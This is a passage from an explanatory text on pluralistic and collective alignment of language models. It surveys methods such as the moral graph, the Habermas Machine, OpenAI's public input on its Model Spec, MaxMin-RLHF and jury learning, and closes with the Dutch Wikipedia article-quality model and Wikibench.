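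Klingefjord and colleagues hope this method will recognise people with relevant experience without anyone having to appoint experts. They looked at 60 interviews in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one value that came up in only about 13 interviews.

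Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with comparable samples, one of them a replication of the Anthropic study, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. Some of the difference may reflect the personal attention, since the median participant spent 15 minutes on a process built around an interview about her own values.

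GPT-4 had a great deal of influence over the wording because it conducted the interviews and wrote the cards and stories. The researchers had instructed it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a good storyteller could perhaps make the opposite change look just as wise. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with people's real accounts of how their values changed. Another check would be to show some participants versions of the stories in which the change of values is reversed.

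The interviews may also keep a disagreement out of the graph without resolving it. Someone who starts from "Abortion is murder" might sincerely endorse a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. That person may still hold the original belief, but the graph doesn't contain it. However, the chatbot only has to advise the girl, and people can agree on how to do that while disagreeing about abortion itself. In about 4% of cases, the researchers found a real conflict and no value that balanced the two sides, so they left the graph without a recommendation.

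Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph but left that to later work, so their study can't show whether users would prefer such a model's answers. Edelman later helped write *Full-Stack Alignment*, the proposal for thick models of value.

### The Habermas Machine

A group that needs a single statement could use a mediator instead. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one from language models. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of free discussion among equals. Participants in Britain used it to discuss public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. Its subject wasn't rules for AI, but a group could draft those in the same way. The cycle runs as follows:

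1. Each member of a small group privately writes her opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given the opinion she wrote.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The members rank these statements and write critiques of the winner.
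6. The language model uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the system selects among them in the same way before the members give their final judgment.

Unlike ordinary preference training, the Habermas Machine predicts a separate ranking for each person and then applies an explicit voting rule, the Schulze method. This rule always selects an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. In the earlier example, a standard reward model favoured warning the writer of the spanner remark. The Schulze method would select deleting the remark, because 60% preferred that to either alternative. A developer can defend either result, but in the Habermas Machine the choice of voting rule is visible.

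The experiments had 5,734 participants. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and they rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were participants given the job, not trained professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator.

Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. On an evenly divided question, that is like four people in a hundred changing sides. Groups whose members only exchanged opinions, without a mediator, didn't converge this way. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, demographically representative of the United Kingdom, produced similar results.

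To find out whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a program that represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Successful statements kept to the majority's position but incorporated dissenters' critiques. Dissenters could therefore change what the group's statement acknowledged, though usually not which side it took.

Members can reject or criticise a statement, but they choose among texts that a model has written. As with preference training, whoever writes the candidates can affect which one wins. Letting members submit their own statements to the election would reduce this influence, though a busy group might still choose the model's more polished prose.

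A mediator rewarded for broad support also has an incentive to write bland statements. The high ratings for clarity and informativeness are evidence that its statements weren't empty, but the human mediators had the same incentive, so doing better than them is a modest achievement. A stricter test would be to ask members separately how the agreed statement applies to a new case. If members of the forum all endorsed a statement on sarcasm but split evenly over the spanner remark, they would have agreed on little more than the wording.

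### OpenAI's public input on its rules

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec, which its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI first funded outside experiments in public input, including the moral graph. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build such input into its products. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the changes OpenAI had made in response to a survey of about the same size.

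The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They didn't write rules or read the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, so the researchers could compare its rankings with the participants'.

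The model's rankings of the answers agreed with people's rankings about 80% of the time. If the researchers counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would score 50%. The figure also depends on the model used to apply the document. OpenAI acknowledges that this model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules, so it may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, even where the rules left the question open. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

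The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules herself. This was slower, but she noticed more. She inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

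OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting a few. Some proposals only clarified the wording of existing principles, while others would have changed the principles. LLMBase, an AI news site, reported that OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI gives a reasonable explanation for not simply following the participants. The survey recorded what individuals preferred on particular prompts, and they didn't necessarily consider wider effects on society, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. But this means the company decided when public opinion was informed enough to count. It was less likely to change a rule in response to public input the more authority the rule had in the Model Spec's hierarchy.

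Judging concrete answers avoids some of the vagueness of a Polis vote because participants can see exactly what they are approving, but somebody else then has to infer the rule from their judgments. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may be wrong. It also focused on the preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

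The table shows how each procedure divided the work.

| Procedure | What participants contribute | How the result is chosen | Who writes the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes | Support in both opinion groups | Researchers, staying close to participants' words |
| Moral graph | Interviews and judgments of wisdom | Majority judgments, then PageRank | GPT-4, with each participant's approval of her own card |
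| Habermas Machine | Opinions, rankings and critiques | Simulated elections, then members' own rankings | A language model |
| OpenAI's survey | Rankings of answers, with reasons | Researchers' proposals, then company review | OpenAI |

### Do the losers accept the result?

Whatever procedure a group uses, some members will dislike the outcome. Political scientists call these members' willingness to accept it as legitimate *losers' consent*. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI could help secure this consent. They argue that research in this field has concentrated on efficient aggregation and consensus, and that premature consensus can silence disagreement. One co-author, Michiel Bakker, had also worked on the Habermas Machine.

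Researchers randomly assigned 181 people in the United States to four conditions. About half first talked for 45 minutes with an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. In a second session, everyone voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. In two of the conditions, people then saw a display that arranged the interviewed participants by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. They had to open three profiles with different views, which included excerpts and recordings of the person describing relevant experiences.

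The researchers then told everyone that the decision had gone against them. They had invented these results because people examine a procedure most closely when they lose. They had also chosen the displayed profiles so that average support matched the invented decision.

Among people who had not done the interview, those who saw the display trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw it trusted the decision more than about 76% of those who didn't. They also said they better understood how the decision was made (0.77) and were somewhat more willing to abide by it (0.34), though the evidence for this last effect is weaker. Their measured support for the policies did not change appreciably, so people can apparently become readier to accept a decision without being persuaded that it is right.

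The interview alone made people feel more heard, but it greatly reduced the benefit of the display. Among people who had done the interview, the display's estimated effect on trust was only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process reacted more strongly when it went against them. This matters for procedures like the moral graph, which require a lot from each participant.

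The comparison was also a weak test of the display, because people without it saw little more than their own vote and a decision. A written summary of both sides might have helped as much. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for reasons as well as numbers. One complained that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason. Others wanted to see who had voted which way, or to have a chance to revise the proposal.

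The experiment also shows that trust can be misplaced. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but was persuaded by hearing a recording of their own interview. The recordings were genuine even though the decision was not. A company could use a similar display to win acceptance for rules it had already chosen, so people on the losing side also need a way to check the result. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code for creating the constitution, so outsiders can recalculate which statements should have passed.

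## How can a system that speaks for a group keep minority views?

Suppose the bicycle forum has an assistant that answers newcomers' questions on the forum's behalf, and a newcomer asks what the forum thinks of teasing people about bad repairs. Of the thousand members, 700 think it's fine and 300 think it isn't. The assistant could work in at least four ways.

| The assistant | What 100 newcomers would hear |
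|---|---|
| always gives the majority answer | "It's fine", 100 times |
| presents every reasonable view | 100 times, that some members accept teasing and others object |
| adopts whichever view the user chooses | Either answer, depending on whose view they ask for |
| matches the split | "It's fine" about 70 times, "It isn't" about 30 times |

If the answers are this short, the majority answer will please the most people. A randomly chosen member agrees with it 70% of the time, but agrees with an assistant that gives each answer as often as members hold it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A developer who rates each answer by how many people like it will therefore choose the majority assistant, and newcomers will not learn from it that 300 members object.

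### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define the other three designs as kinds of pluralism:

- *Overton pluralism.* The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, meaning those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind them or with substantial support in the population. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response contains everything in W(x).
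- *Steerable pluralism.* Given a question and a perspective, such as a school of thought or a group of people, the model's response faithfully reflects that perspective.
- *Distributional pluralism.* The model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

Each kind can fail. An Overton assistant might give the 300 objectors no more space than five members who think threats are funny, creating a false balance. It could avoid this by saying how many people hold each view, though Sorensen and colleagues noted that models in 2024 had trouble doing so. An Overton assistant also can't help when a moderator must either delete a post or leave it up.

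Steering doesn't help a newcomer who doesn't know there is another view to ask for. The developer must also decide which perspectives to offer, and a broad one such as "older members" can lead to stereotypes.

A distributional assistant tells each newcomer only one view, so 30 of the hundred would think the forum disapproves of teasing. If it moderated the forum, it would delete the same joke three times in ten. It would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer excluded those opinions. The developer still has to decide whose opinions to count.

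### Why training favours the majority

Training a model only to predict text encourages it to match how opinions are divided in that text. If 70% of the people who discuss teasing in the training text accept it, the best predictions give acceptance a 70% probability and other views 30%. Preference training rewards the answers people choose, so it pushes the model towards the more popular view.

Preference training can make a minority answer much rarer than it was in the starting model. In theory, the usual form of this training, done optimally, multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A 70–30 preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores. If the starting model gives the majority answer 70% of the time, training raises that to 84%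 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it rises to more than 99.9%, and the minority answer practically disappears.

Sorensen and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing several models before and after such training. They measured the distance between each model's answers to survey questions and people's answers, where 0 means that the two sets of answers have the same proportions. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers grew from 0.37 to 0.53, and for Gemma it grew from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance between Japanese and American people's answers was only 0.26. The distance between models and people grew in nearly every comparison, though not in one using GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. The models are now old and the questions were multiple-choice, so this is weak evidence about how current models answer in conversation.

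Preference training also can't teach a model to give an answer that raters never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the raters' choices won't show this difference.

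The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose one of four responses to each. One was a standard response from a Llama model. Of the three that the researchers prepared, two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. For most requests, the values lay on one of two scales that sociologists use to compare countries. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression.

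People in every country varied widely, but all 21 language models leaned towards secular and self-expressive responses in English. Only 41% of people had scores in the range that the models covered. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, on average.

Some of the variation among people is probably chance, because each person's scores came from about 14 choices at most, while the researchers sampled each model 20 times on every request. This wouldn't explain why the models all lean the same way.

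Zhang and colleagues got more varied responses by asking a single model to write four at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. They then trained models to favour each kind of value. Models trained on ordinary candidate responses did little better than chance against the original models, while those trained on the varied candidates won about 70–90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that models can learn these values from varied candidates, but because GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, it doesn't show whether people would like the resulting models.

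The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people responded to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see divisions in opinion, such as a 70–30 split, that having only one rater per prompt could not show.

### How much of a debate do models cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the views people hold on a question appear in a model's answer. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each of them three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, voted on at least ten statements by others, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight models represented them. The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion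 groups. They counted a view as covered if the group that held it gave the response an average rating of at least 4, and calculated

coverage = number of views covered / number of views found.

The benchmark score is the average coverage over all questions. The models scored 0.35 to 0.41. Covering one view per question would score 0.17, and covering every view would score 1. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69.

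This measure treats all views equally. On gun control, the researchers found six views. A response that covered the largest (held by 61% of participants) and one other (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, but it would score 0.66 if each view counted in proportion to its supporters. On this weighted measure, the models averaged 0.48, and most scored below the 0.52 that a model would get by covering only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view often disagree about whether a response represents it.

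A high score doesn't always mean the answer is good. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective can make another group like the response less, and that long answers are harder to read. A model could also add views that nobody holds without losing coverage. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that people support. If members hold four views on teasing and the assistant presents five, including three that members hold, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5.

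*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views when they had information about the user's beliefs. A newcomer who mentions that he loves banter might therefore hear less about the 300 members who object to it, though he probably needs to hear about them more than most newcomers do.

Using several models to supply the views can raise coverage. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a main model summarises comments from smaller models that represent different communities. This improved coverage of values by up to 50.3%. But Wu and Bodhwani note that such a system can't recover the perspective of a community that has no model.

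### Predicting what each person would say

Developers who ask several people to label the same remark often keep only the majority's label. A remark that 70 of 100 people accept then looks the same as one that all 100 accept. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often remove examples on which raters disagree, so a model learns to imitate agreement where there isn't any.

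An annotator-level model keeps every label together with a record of who gave it. It takes a remark and a person as its input and predicts that person's label. Training adjusts the model to minimise

−Σ log P(label given by person i to remark x | i, x),

where the sum covers every label that anyone gave. A confident wrong prediction about a member of the minority therefore costs as much as one about a member of the majority. The model can also learn a short list of numbers that describes each person's tendencies, which helps it predict the labels of people who have rated few remarks.

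Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such predictions to make decisions. In the general form that Sorensen and colleagues describe, the developer:

1. chooses the members of a jury;
2. predicts how each juror would judge a response, for example with a separate model for each juror;
3. combines these judgments by a stated rule.

Suppose a model predicts that 20% of long-standing members and 70% of newcomers would object to a certain joke. If newcomers are a tenth of the forum, a twelve-person jury with the same proportions would contain three objectors on average. A jury with nine newcomers would contain about seven, enough to delete the joke. The jury's composition can therefore decide the verdict, and members can openly argue about who should sit on it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving extra seats to under-represented users, who sometimes face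 more harassment.

The main difficulty is that predicting individuals takes a lot of data. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings from their written views and their ratings of other responses. Its predictions ranked the models much as people's own ratings did, with a correlation of 0.88. But a ranking can be good even if the predictions about each person aren't accurate. A predicted juror also can't raise a new point, whereas people who used the Habermas Machine could criticise a draft and see their criticism in the revision.

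### Training for the worst-served group

A developer can also keep separate scores for different groups and train the model to help whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose this after deriving an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward model. Their method first learns several reward models, without needing to know in advance who belongs to which group. In outline, it starts with rough reward models and repeats two steps:

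1. Estimate which reward model best explains each person's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people it explains best.

It then trains the language model, π, to achieve

max over π of [ min over groups g of (average score that group g gives to π's answers) ],

normally with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table applies this rule to three policies on teasing, with invented scores.

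| Policy | Score from the 700 | Score from the 300 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all teasing | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 1 |
| Allow it between members who know each other | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Ban it | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |

Training for the average would favour allowing all teasing, while training for the worst-served group would favour the compromise. There are also rules in between. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula in which the value of a policy to *n* people with scores j₁, …, jₙ is

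w = ( (j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α grows, it approaches the lowest score. With the scores above, allowing all teasing still wins by 6.9 to 6.7 when α is 0.25, but the compromise wins by 6.7 to 6.3 when α is 0.5, so a fairly mild concern for equality is enough to change the policy here.

The max-min rule can give a tiny group control. Suppose ten members dislike nearly everything and score the three policies 0, 0.5 and 1. If the method treats them as a separate group, it will choose to ban teasing, the policy the 700 rate worst. Whether it treats them separately depends partly on how many reward models the developer chose to fit.

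Comparing groups' scores is also difficult. Only the differences between a group's scores affect the choices a reward model predicts, so a developer could add 5 to all of one group's scores without changing any prediction. But this might change which group counts as worst served. *MPO* (2025), which presents an alternative, reports that the method takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models, and that training can be unstable.

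### Several agreements instead of one

All these methods still produce one model or one ruling for everybody. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, instead let people settle into groups, each with its own agreement. Each person starts with a set of weights for different values, a rating of how well each option serves each value, and limits on how far she is willing to move. The algorithm works as follows:

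1. Link any two people whose weights and ratings differ by less than both people's limits.
2. Move each person a little towards the people she is linked to, and a little back towards her own original view.
3. Check the links again, dropping people who are now too far apart and adding people who have come close enough.
4. Repeat until the positions settle. People who are still linked, directly or through others, form a group and share an agreement.

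For a person's weights, written Ω_i, step 2 is

Ω_i(t+1) = P[ Ω_i(t) + ε Σ (Ω_j(t) − Ω_i(t)) + s(t) ∇u_i(Ω_i(t)) ].

The sum covers the people she is linked to, and ε controls how quickly she moves towards them. The last term pulls her back towards her original weights, most strongly on the values she cares about most. The step size s(t) shrinks over time. P adjusts the result so it remains a valid set of weights. The same kind of formula updates her ratings.

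Suppose four members rate the kindness of teasing at 7, 6, 2 and 1 on a seven-point scale, give kindness equal weight, and won't link with anyone 2 or more points away. The algorithm produces two agreements, at 6.5 and 1.5. A single agreement for all four would be 4, at least 2 points from every member's rating.

The limits don't cap how far a person can move in total, because the algorithm compares people's current positions with one another, not with where they started. If seven members rate teasing from 1 to 7, one at each point, each is close enough to the next to link. All seven could end up at 4, which would move the members at both ends by 3 points, beyond their limit of 2.

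Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân in the Netherlands, who had evaluated six energy policies in 2020. With the strictest limits, the algorithm produced 45 groups, many with only one person. Looser limits produced 8 groups, then 3, then 1. Among the 8 groups, one ranked becoming the country's supplier of sustainable energy first and another ranked it last. A single agreement would have hidden this conflict. Residents' views were closer to their own group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone, which is expected when people only have to agree with others who hold similar views. The researchers chose the limits themselves, based on the distances between residents' views, so the test doesn't show how far the residents would have compromised.

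### When a model speaks for a named group

In another test, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues treated each of 36 European countries as one person. With moderate limits, the countries formed two groups, one more religious than the other. Italy joined the more religious group, so the agreement representing an Italian atheist would suit her badly.

Language models can make similar mistakes when someone asks them to speak for a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models misportray and flatten identity groups when they do this. Misportraying a group means giving it views that its members don't hold, and flattening it means giving all its members the same view. If someone asks a model what the women on the bicycle forum think of teasing, it might invent an objection that none of them has raised, or report a real objection and leave out the women who enjoy teasing.

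Good results for a whole population can hide such errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. It correctly predicts that half of all the people choose A, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A model with a small total error can also miss a minority view entirely. If members of a group divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of them, but its prediction doesn't show that anyone holds the third view.

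Steering a model towards a group can make its answers less accurate. Suppose 70% of the assistant's normal answers favour teasing, while the forum's women are evenly divided. When someone asks it to answer as a woman, only 10% of its answers favour teasing. The shift is in the right direction but too large, so the error grows from 20 points to 40. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing steered answers with what members of the group actually say, including on questions where groups hardly differ. If a model's answers differ by group on those questions, it is probably relying on a stereotype.

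Dividing people into ever smaller groups isn't a solution. Splitting a survey of 1,000 people by two genders, five age bands, five religions and four regions produces 200 groups, with an average of five people each. In a group of five, one person's answer can change the result by 20 percentage points. Researchers can partly compensate by combining information from similar groups, but they have to assume that those groups really are similar.

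Another solution is to group people by their opinions, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, or to predict each person's views separately. Both approaches avoid assuming that all women think alike. But a statistical cluster may mean nothing to the people in it, who may have voted the same way for different reasons. And without demographic labels, the forum couldn't check whether its assistant served women worse than men. It seems best to use labels to test a system, but to rely on people's own judgments to decide what it should say for them.

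### Who decides which minorities count?

Every method needs some way to decide which views to keep. Sorensen and colleagues say a view can count as reasonable if "significant swaths" of a population would agree with it, but they don't say how many people that requires. Whether a view qualifies may also depend on which population the developer asks. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani collected, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose judgments defined success. Some of these studied more than one combination, which made 38 cases in total. Of those, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only 4 Overton pluralism. All four Overton cases took the reasonable views from a general population rather than a particular country or subgroup. A view that is common among newcomers but rare elsewhere could therefore not be counted as reasonable.

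Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders as the groups, whatever their size, whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability a decision materially affects. This would protect the few newcomers who receive most of the teasing. But a rule on teasing affects nearly everyone on the forum to some degree, and the definition doesn't determine how much weight each group should have.

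How much space each side gets also depends on how the developer divides up the views. If the assistant gives each view equal space and the developer treats the objectors as holding one view, they get half of the answer. If the developer separates objectors who think teasing is cruel from those who think it drives newcomers away, the objectors together get two thirds, though nobody has changed their mind. Allocating space by number of supporters avoids this problem but leaves small groups with little space. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, conclude that combining people's values is fundamentally a normative and social choice problem, not merely one of optimisation.

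This is a serious objection to any claim that a pluralistic system is neutral, but it isn't a reason to prefer the majority assistant, whose developer has also decided how much minorities count by giving them no weight. A developer can at least publish the criterion for including a view and let people whose views it excludes challenge the decision. But this, like the right to reopen a meta-consensus, does little to help someone in Carmita Wood's position.

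### When everyone has to follow the same rule

The assistant can describe two views of teasing, but a moderator must either delete a post or leave it up, so no method can give both sides the ruling they want. Max-min training may find a compromise where one exists, but the result still applies to members who preferred something else.

The best reply is to separate the description of a group from the decision about what it should do. Wu and Bodhwani make this distinction and point out that the two tasks can require different methods. A system that estimates opinion should report the split as it is, while a system that helps people deliberate may highlight neglected arguments. The forum's assistant could tell a newcomer, "The rules allow teasing, but about three in ten members object to it, mainly because it puts beginners off." Newcomers would then learn the minority's view and reasons even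 though the minority lost the decision. Courts do something similar when they publish dissenting opinions. If the forum repeats its survey, the moderators can see whether the minority is growing and reopen the question.

A forum can also make fewer decisions that bind everyone, for example by allowing teasing in the joke thread and banning it in the thread for beginners. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the Dutch municipality could propose different policies in different areas. This works less well if members can't easily avoid the places where others make the rules, or if one group's choice affects everybody. For example, if neighbourhoods choose different ways to generate electricity, a wind farm in one may spoil the view from another.

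Some minorities need protection more than they need an accurate description. If most members enjoyed jokes about a disabled member, the assistant's mention of her objection would be little comfort to her. Adding up scores can't guarantee that protection, so Bao and colleagues argue that some requirements should be hard limits. The forum could forbid such jokes however popular they were. Its members would have to agree on that limit separately, because they can't learn from a 70–30 split, or from a faithful report of it, which interests a majority may not override.

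## Does a model change the norms it is built to represent?

The forum's members already hold views on teasing, so its assistant can report that three in ten object to it. Sometimes a group has no settled view, and its members may form one only while helping to build the system. But once people rely on a system that reflects their past norms, those norms may become harder to change.

### How Dutch Wikipedia got its quality scale

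Editors of the Dutch-language Wikipedia had tried since 2004 to agree on a scale for the quality of articles. They had a tag for the poorest articles, *beginnetje* ("little beginning"), and one for the best, *etalage* ("shop window"), but no definitions for anything in between. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how some of these editors finally produced a scale while helping to develop an AI model to apply it.

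The project began at a meeting of Wikipedia developers in May 2019, where Dutch editors asked about the models that rated articles on English Wikipedia. English Wikipedia already had a quality scale, but the Dutch editors didn't want to adopt it, partly because their guidelines for writing articles were different. A year later, when one of them proposed the project on Dutch Wikipedia's main discussion page, other editors doubted that an AI system could judge quality, or feared losing control of their content. They agreed to a voluntary experiment. Over the next year and a half, the Dutch scale and model went through three versions.

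| Version | The scale, from A (best) to E | The model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and E are the two existing tags. B is "not quite A", D is "no longer E", and C is an article of 3,000 to 5,000 bytes. | Learns from tags that editors had added or removed, and from length |
| 2 | C requires an infobox (a summary panel), and D requires at least one source. | Learns from the same data, but detects infoboxes and sources better |
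| 3 | The source requirement moves up to C and becomes looser. | Learns from 160 articles, 32 for each class |

Everyone involved knew the first scale was too simple. The developers hoped its mistakes would lead editors to explain what they meant by quality. They used the first model to rate every article, picked 20 at random from each of the five predicted classes, and posted the 100 predictions for comment. One editor wrote that an article rated C seemed to meet the criteria but deserved a D because its only source was a single report. Another wanted to move a badly sourced article from D down to E. A third objected that E was for barely started articles, unless the editors could agree on a measurable way to include bad ones too. The editors wrote the second scale after this discussion.

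The developers then needed examples of the three middle classes, so they used the second model to choose 100 articles, and three editors labelled each one. The editors disagreed about 56 of them. Their discussion soon turned to the rule that every article above E needs at least one source. Several editors had applied it strictly, even to older articles that looked good but recorded their sources in an unusual place, such as a comment attached to an edit. The editors moved the requirement up to C and decided that a general source under a heading like "literature" could count. The developers trained the third model partly on labels that the editors had revised to fit the new scale. It put 80.8% of articles in the right class, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five equal classes.

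Editors could also turn on an add-on that showed the model's predictions as they browsed. A site administrator, who co-authored the paper, set up a page where people could report odd predictions. She named it after a Dutch expression for things that don't belong, roughly "strange ducks in the pond". Every week she discussed the new reports with other editors and took a summary to the developers.

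### Is the model wrong, or the guideline?

An odd prediction isn't always wrong. Halfaker and colleagues give a procedure for deciding what to change, with three main outcomes.

| Does the prediction follow the guideline? | Is the guideline right? | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model |
| Yes | No | The guideline, and then the model |
| Yes | Yes | The reader's understanding of the guideline |

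Suppose the bicycle forum's assistant deletes the spanner remark and several members complain. They might find that the rule allows teasing and the assistant misapplied it. They might find that the assistant applied the rule correctly but the rule is too strict, as with the Dutch source requirement. Or they might talk it over and decide that the remark was a personal attack after all. If a model departs from a bad guideline, the guideline also has to change, but the model's prediction may have been right.

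Halfaker and colleagues use this procedure to explain the "collective meaning cycle". A community turns its shared understanding into policies, its policies into more detailed guidelines, and its guidelines into a model that people use in their work. Each step loses or distorts something. But when people argue about a strange prediction, they can revise the guideline, the policy or even their understanding of their goals. Halfaker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to align a model with a fixed document. This fits Hadfield's view that a norm is a continuing process.

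The case also suggests why specific examples can help when votes on general principles produce only vague agreement. Nobody on Dutch Wikipedia would have opposed "good articles have sources", but the editors discovered their disagreements when they had to label an old article with its source in the wrong place. According to the administrator, working on the model also kept people focused on whether the scale was useful rather than whether it was correct.

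It isn't clear how much of their shared understanding the editors already had and how much they created. The 56 disagreements suggest that much of it was new. Moving the source requirement looks like a decision, since some editors had applied the old rule consistently. A small group of volunteers developed the new scale, so their agreement is weak evidence that Dutch editors in general expect one another to use it.

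This is a single case, reported by the people who ran the project. They hadn't planned it as a research study and had no comparison group that discussed quality without a model, so the weekly meetings and a persistent organiser might have been enough without the model. The accuracy figure is uncertain because there were so few articles, and it measures agreement with labels that the editors had partly settled through discussion. The editors who commented on the first 100 articles could see the model's ratings, which may have influenced their own. If so, some of the later agreement could have come from the model.

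### Wikibench

The third Dutch model learned from the labels the editors agreed on, so its training data no longer showed their earlier disagreements. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a tool for English Wikipedia, keeps both the individual and the agreed labels. Editors use it to choose edits, label them and discuss them. The labels record whether an edit damages the article and whether its author acted in good faith. Each editor gives an individual label and says how confident she is, and the group then agrees on a primary label.

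Twelve editors used the tool in a field study and collected 757 edits. People agreed with high confidence on most of the edits that had several labels. When they disagreed, the edit was probably ambiguous if they were unsure, but they probably had different standards if they were confident. For example, one edit split a link in a way that broke the style guide but made the sentence easier to read. Some editors considered this damage, and others replied that the style guide wasn't mandatory.

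Unlike the Dutch project, this one included a check by editors outside the group. Kuo and colleagues took 33 edits on which the group's primary labels differed from those single editors had given under an older system. Five other editors, who saw neither set of labels, discussed the edits on ordinary wiki pages and reached their own consensus, which matched the Wikibench labels more often than the older ones. The test was small, but it is some evidence that one group's discussion can predict what another group from the same community would decide.

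Kuo and colleagues also used the labels to compare two models that detect damaging edits. ORES was trained on editors' explicit judgments, and Revert-Risk on which edits people later undid. Given a random damaging edit and a random harmless one, ORES scores the damaging edit higher 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. Revert-Risk had done better in the developers' own evaluation, which used past reverts as the right answers. But people undo edits for many reasons. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an edit that repaired his vandalism, and Revert-Risk rated the repair as damaging.

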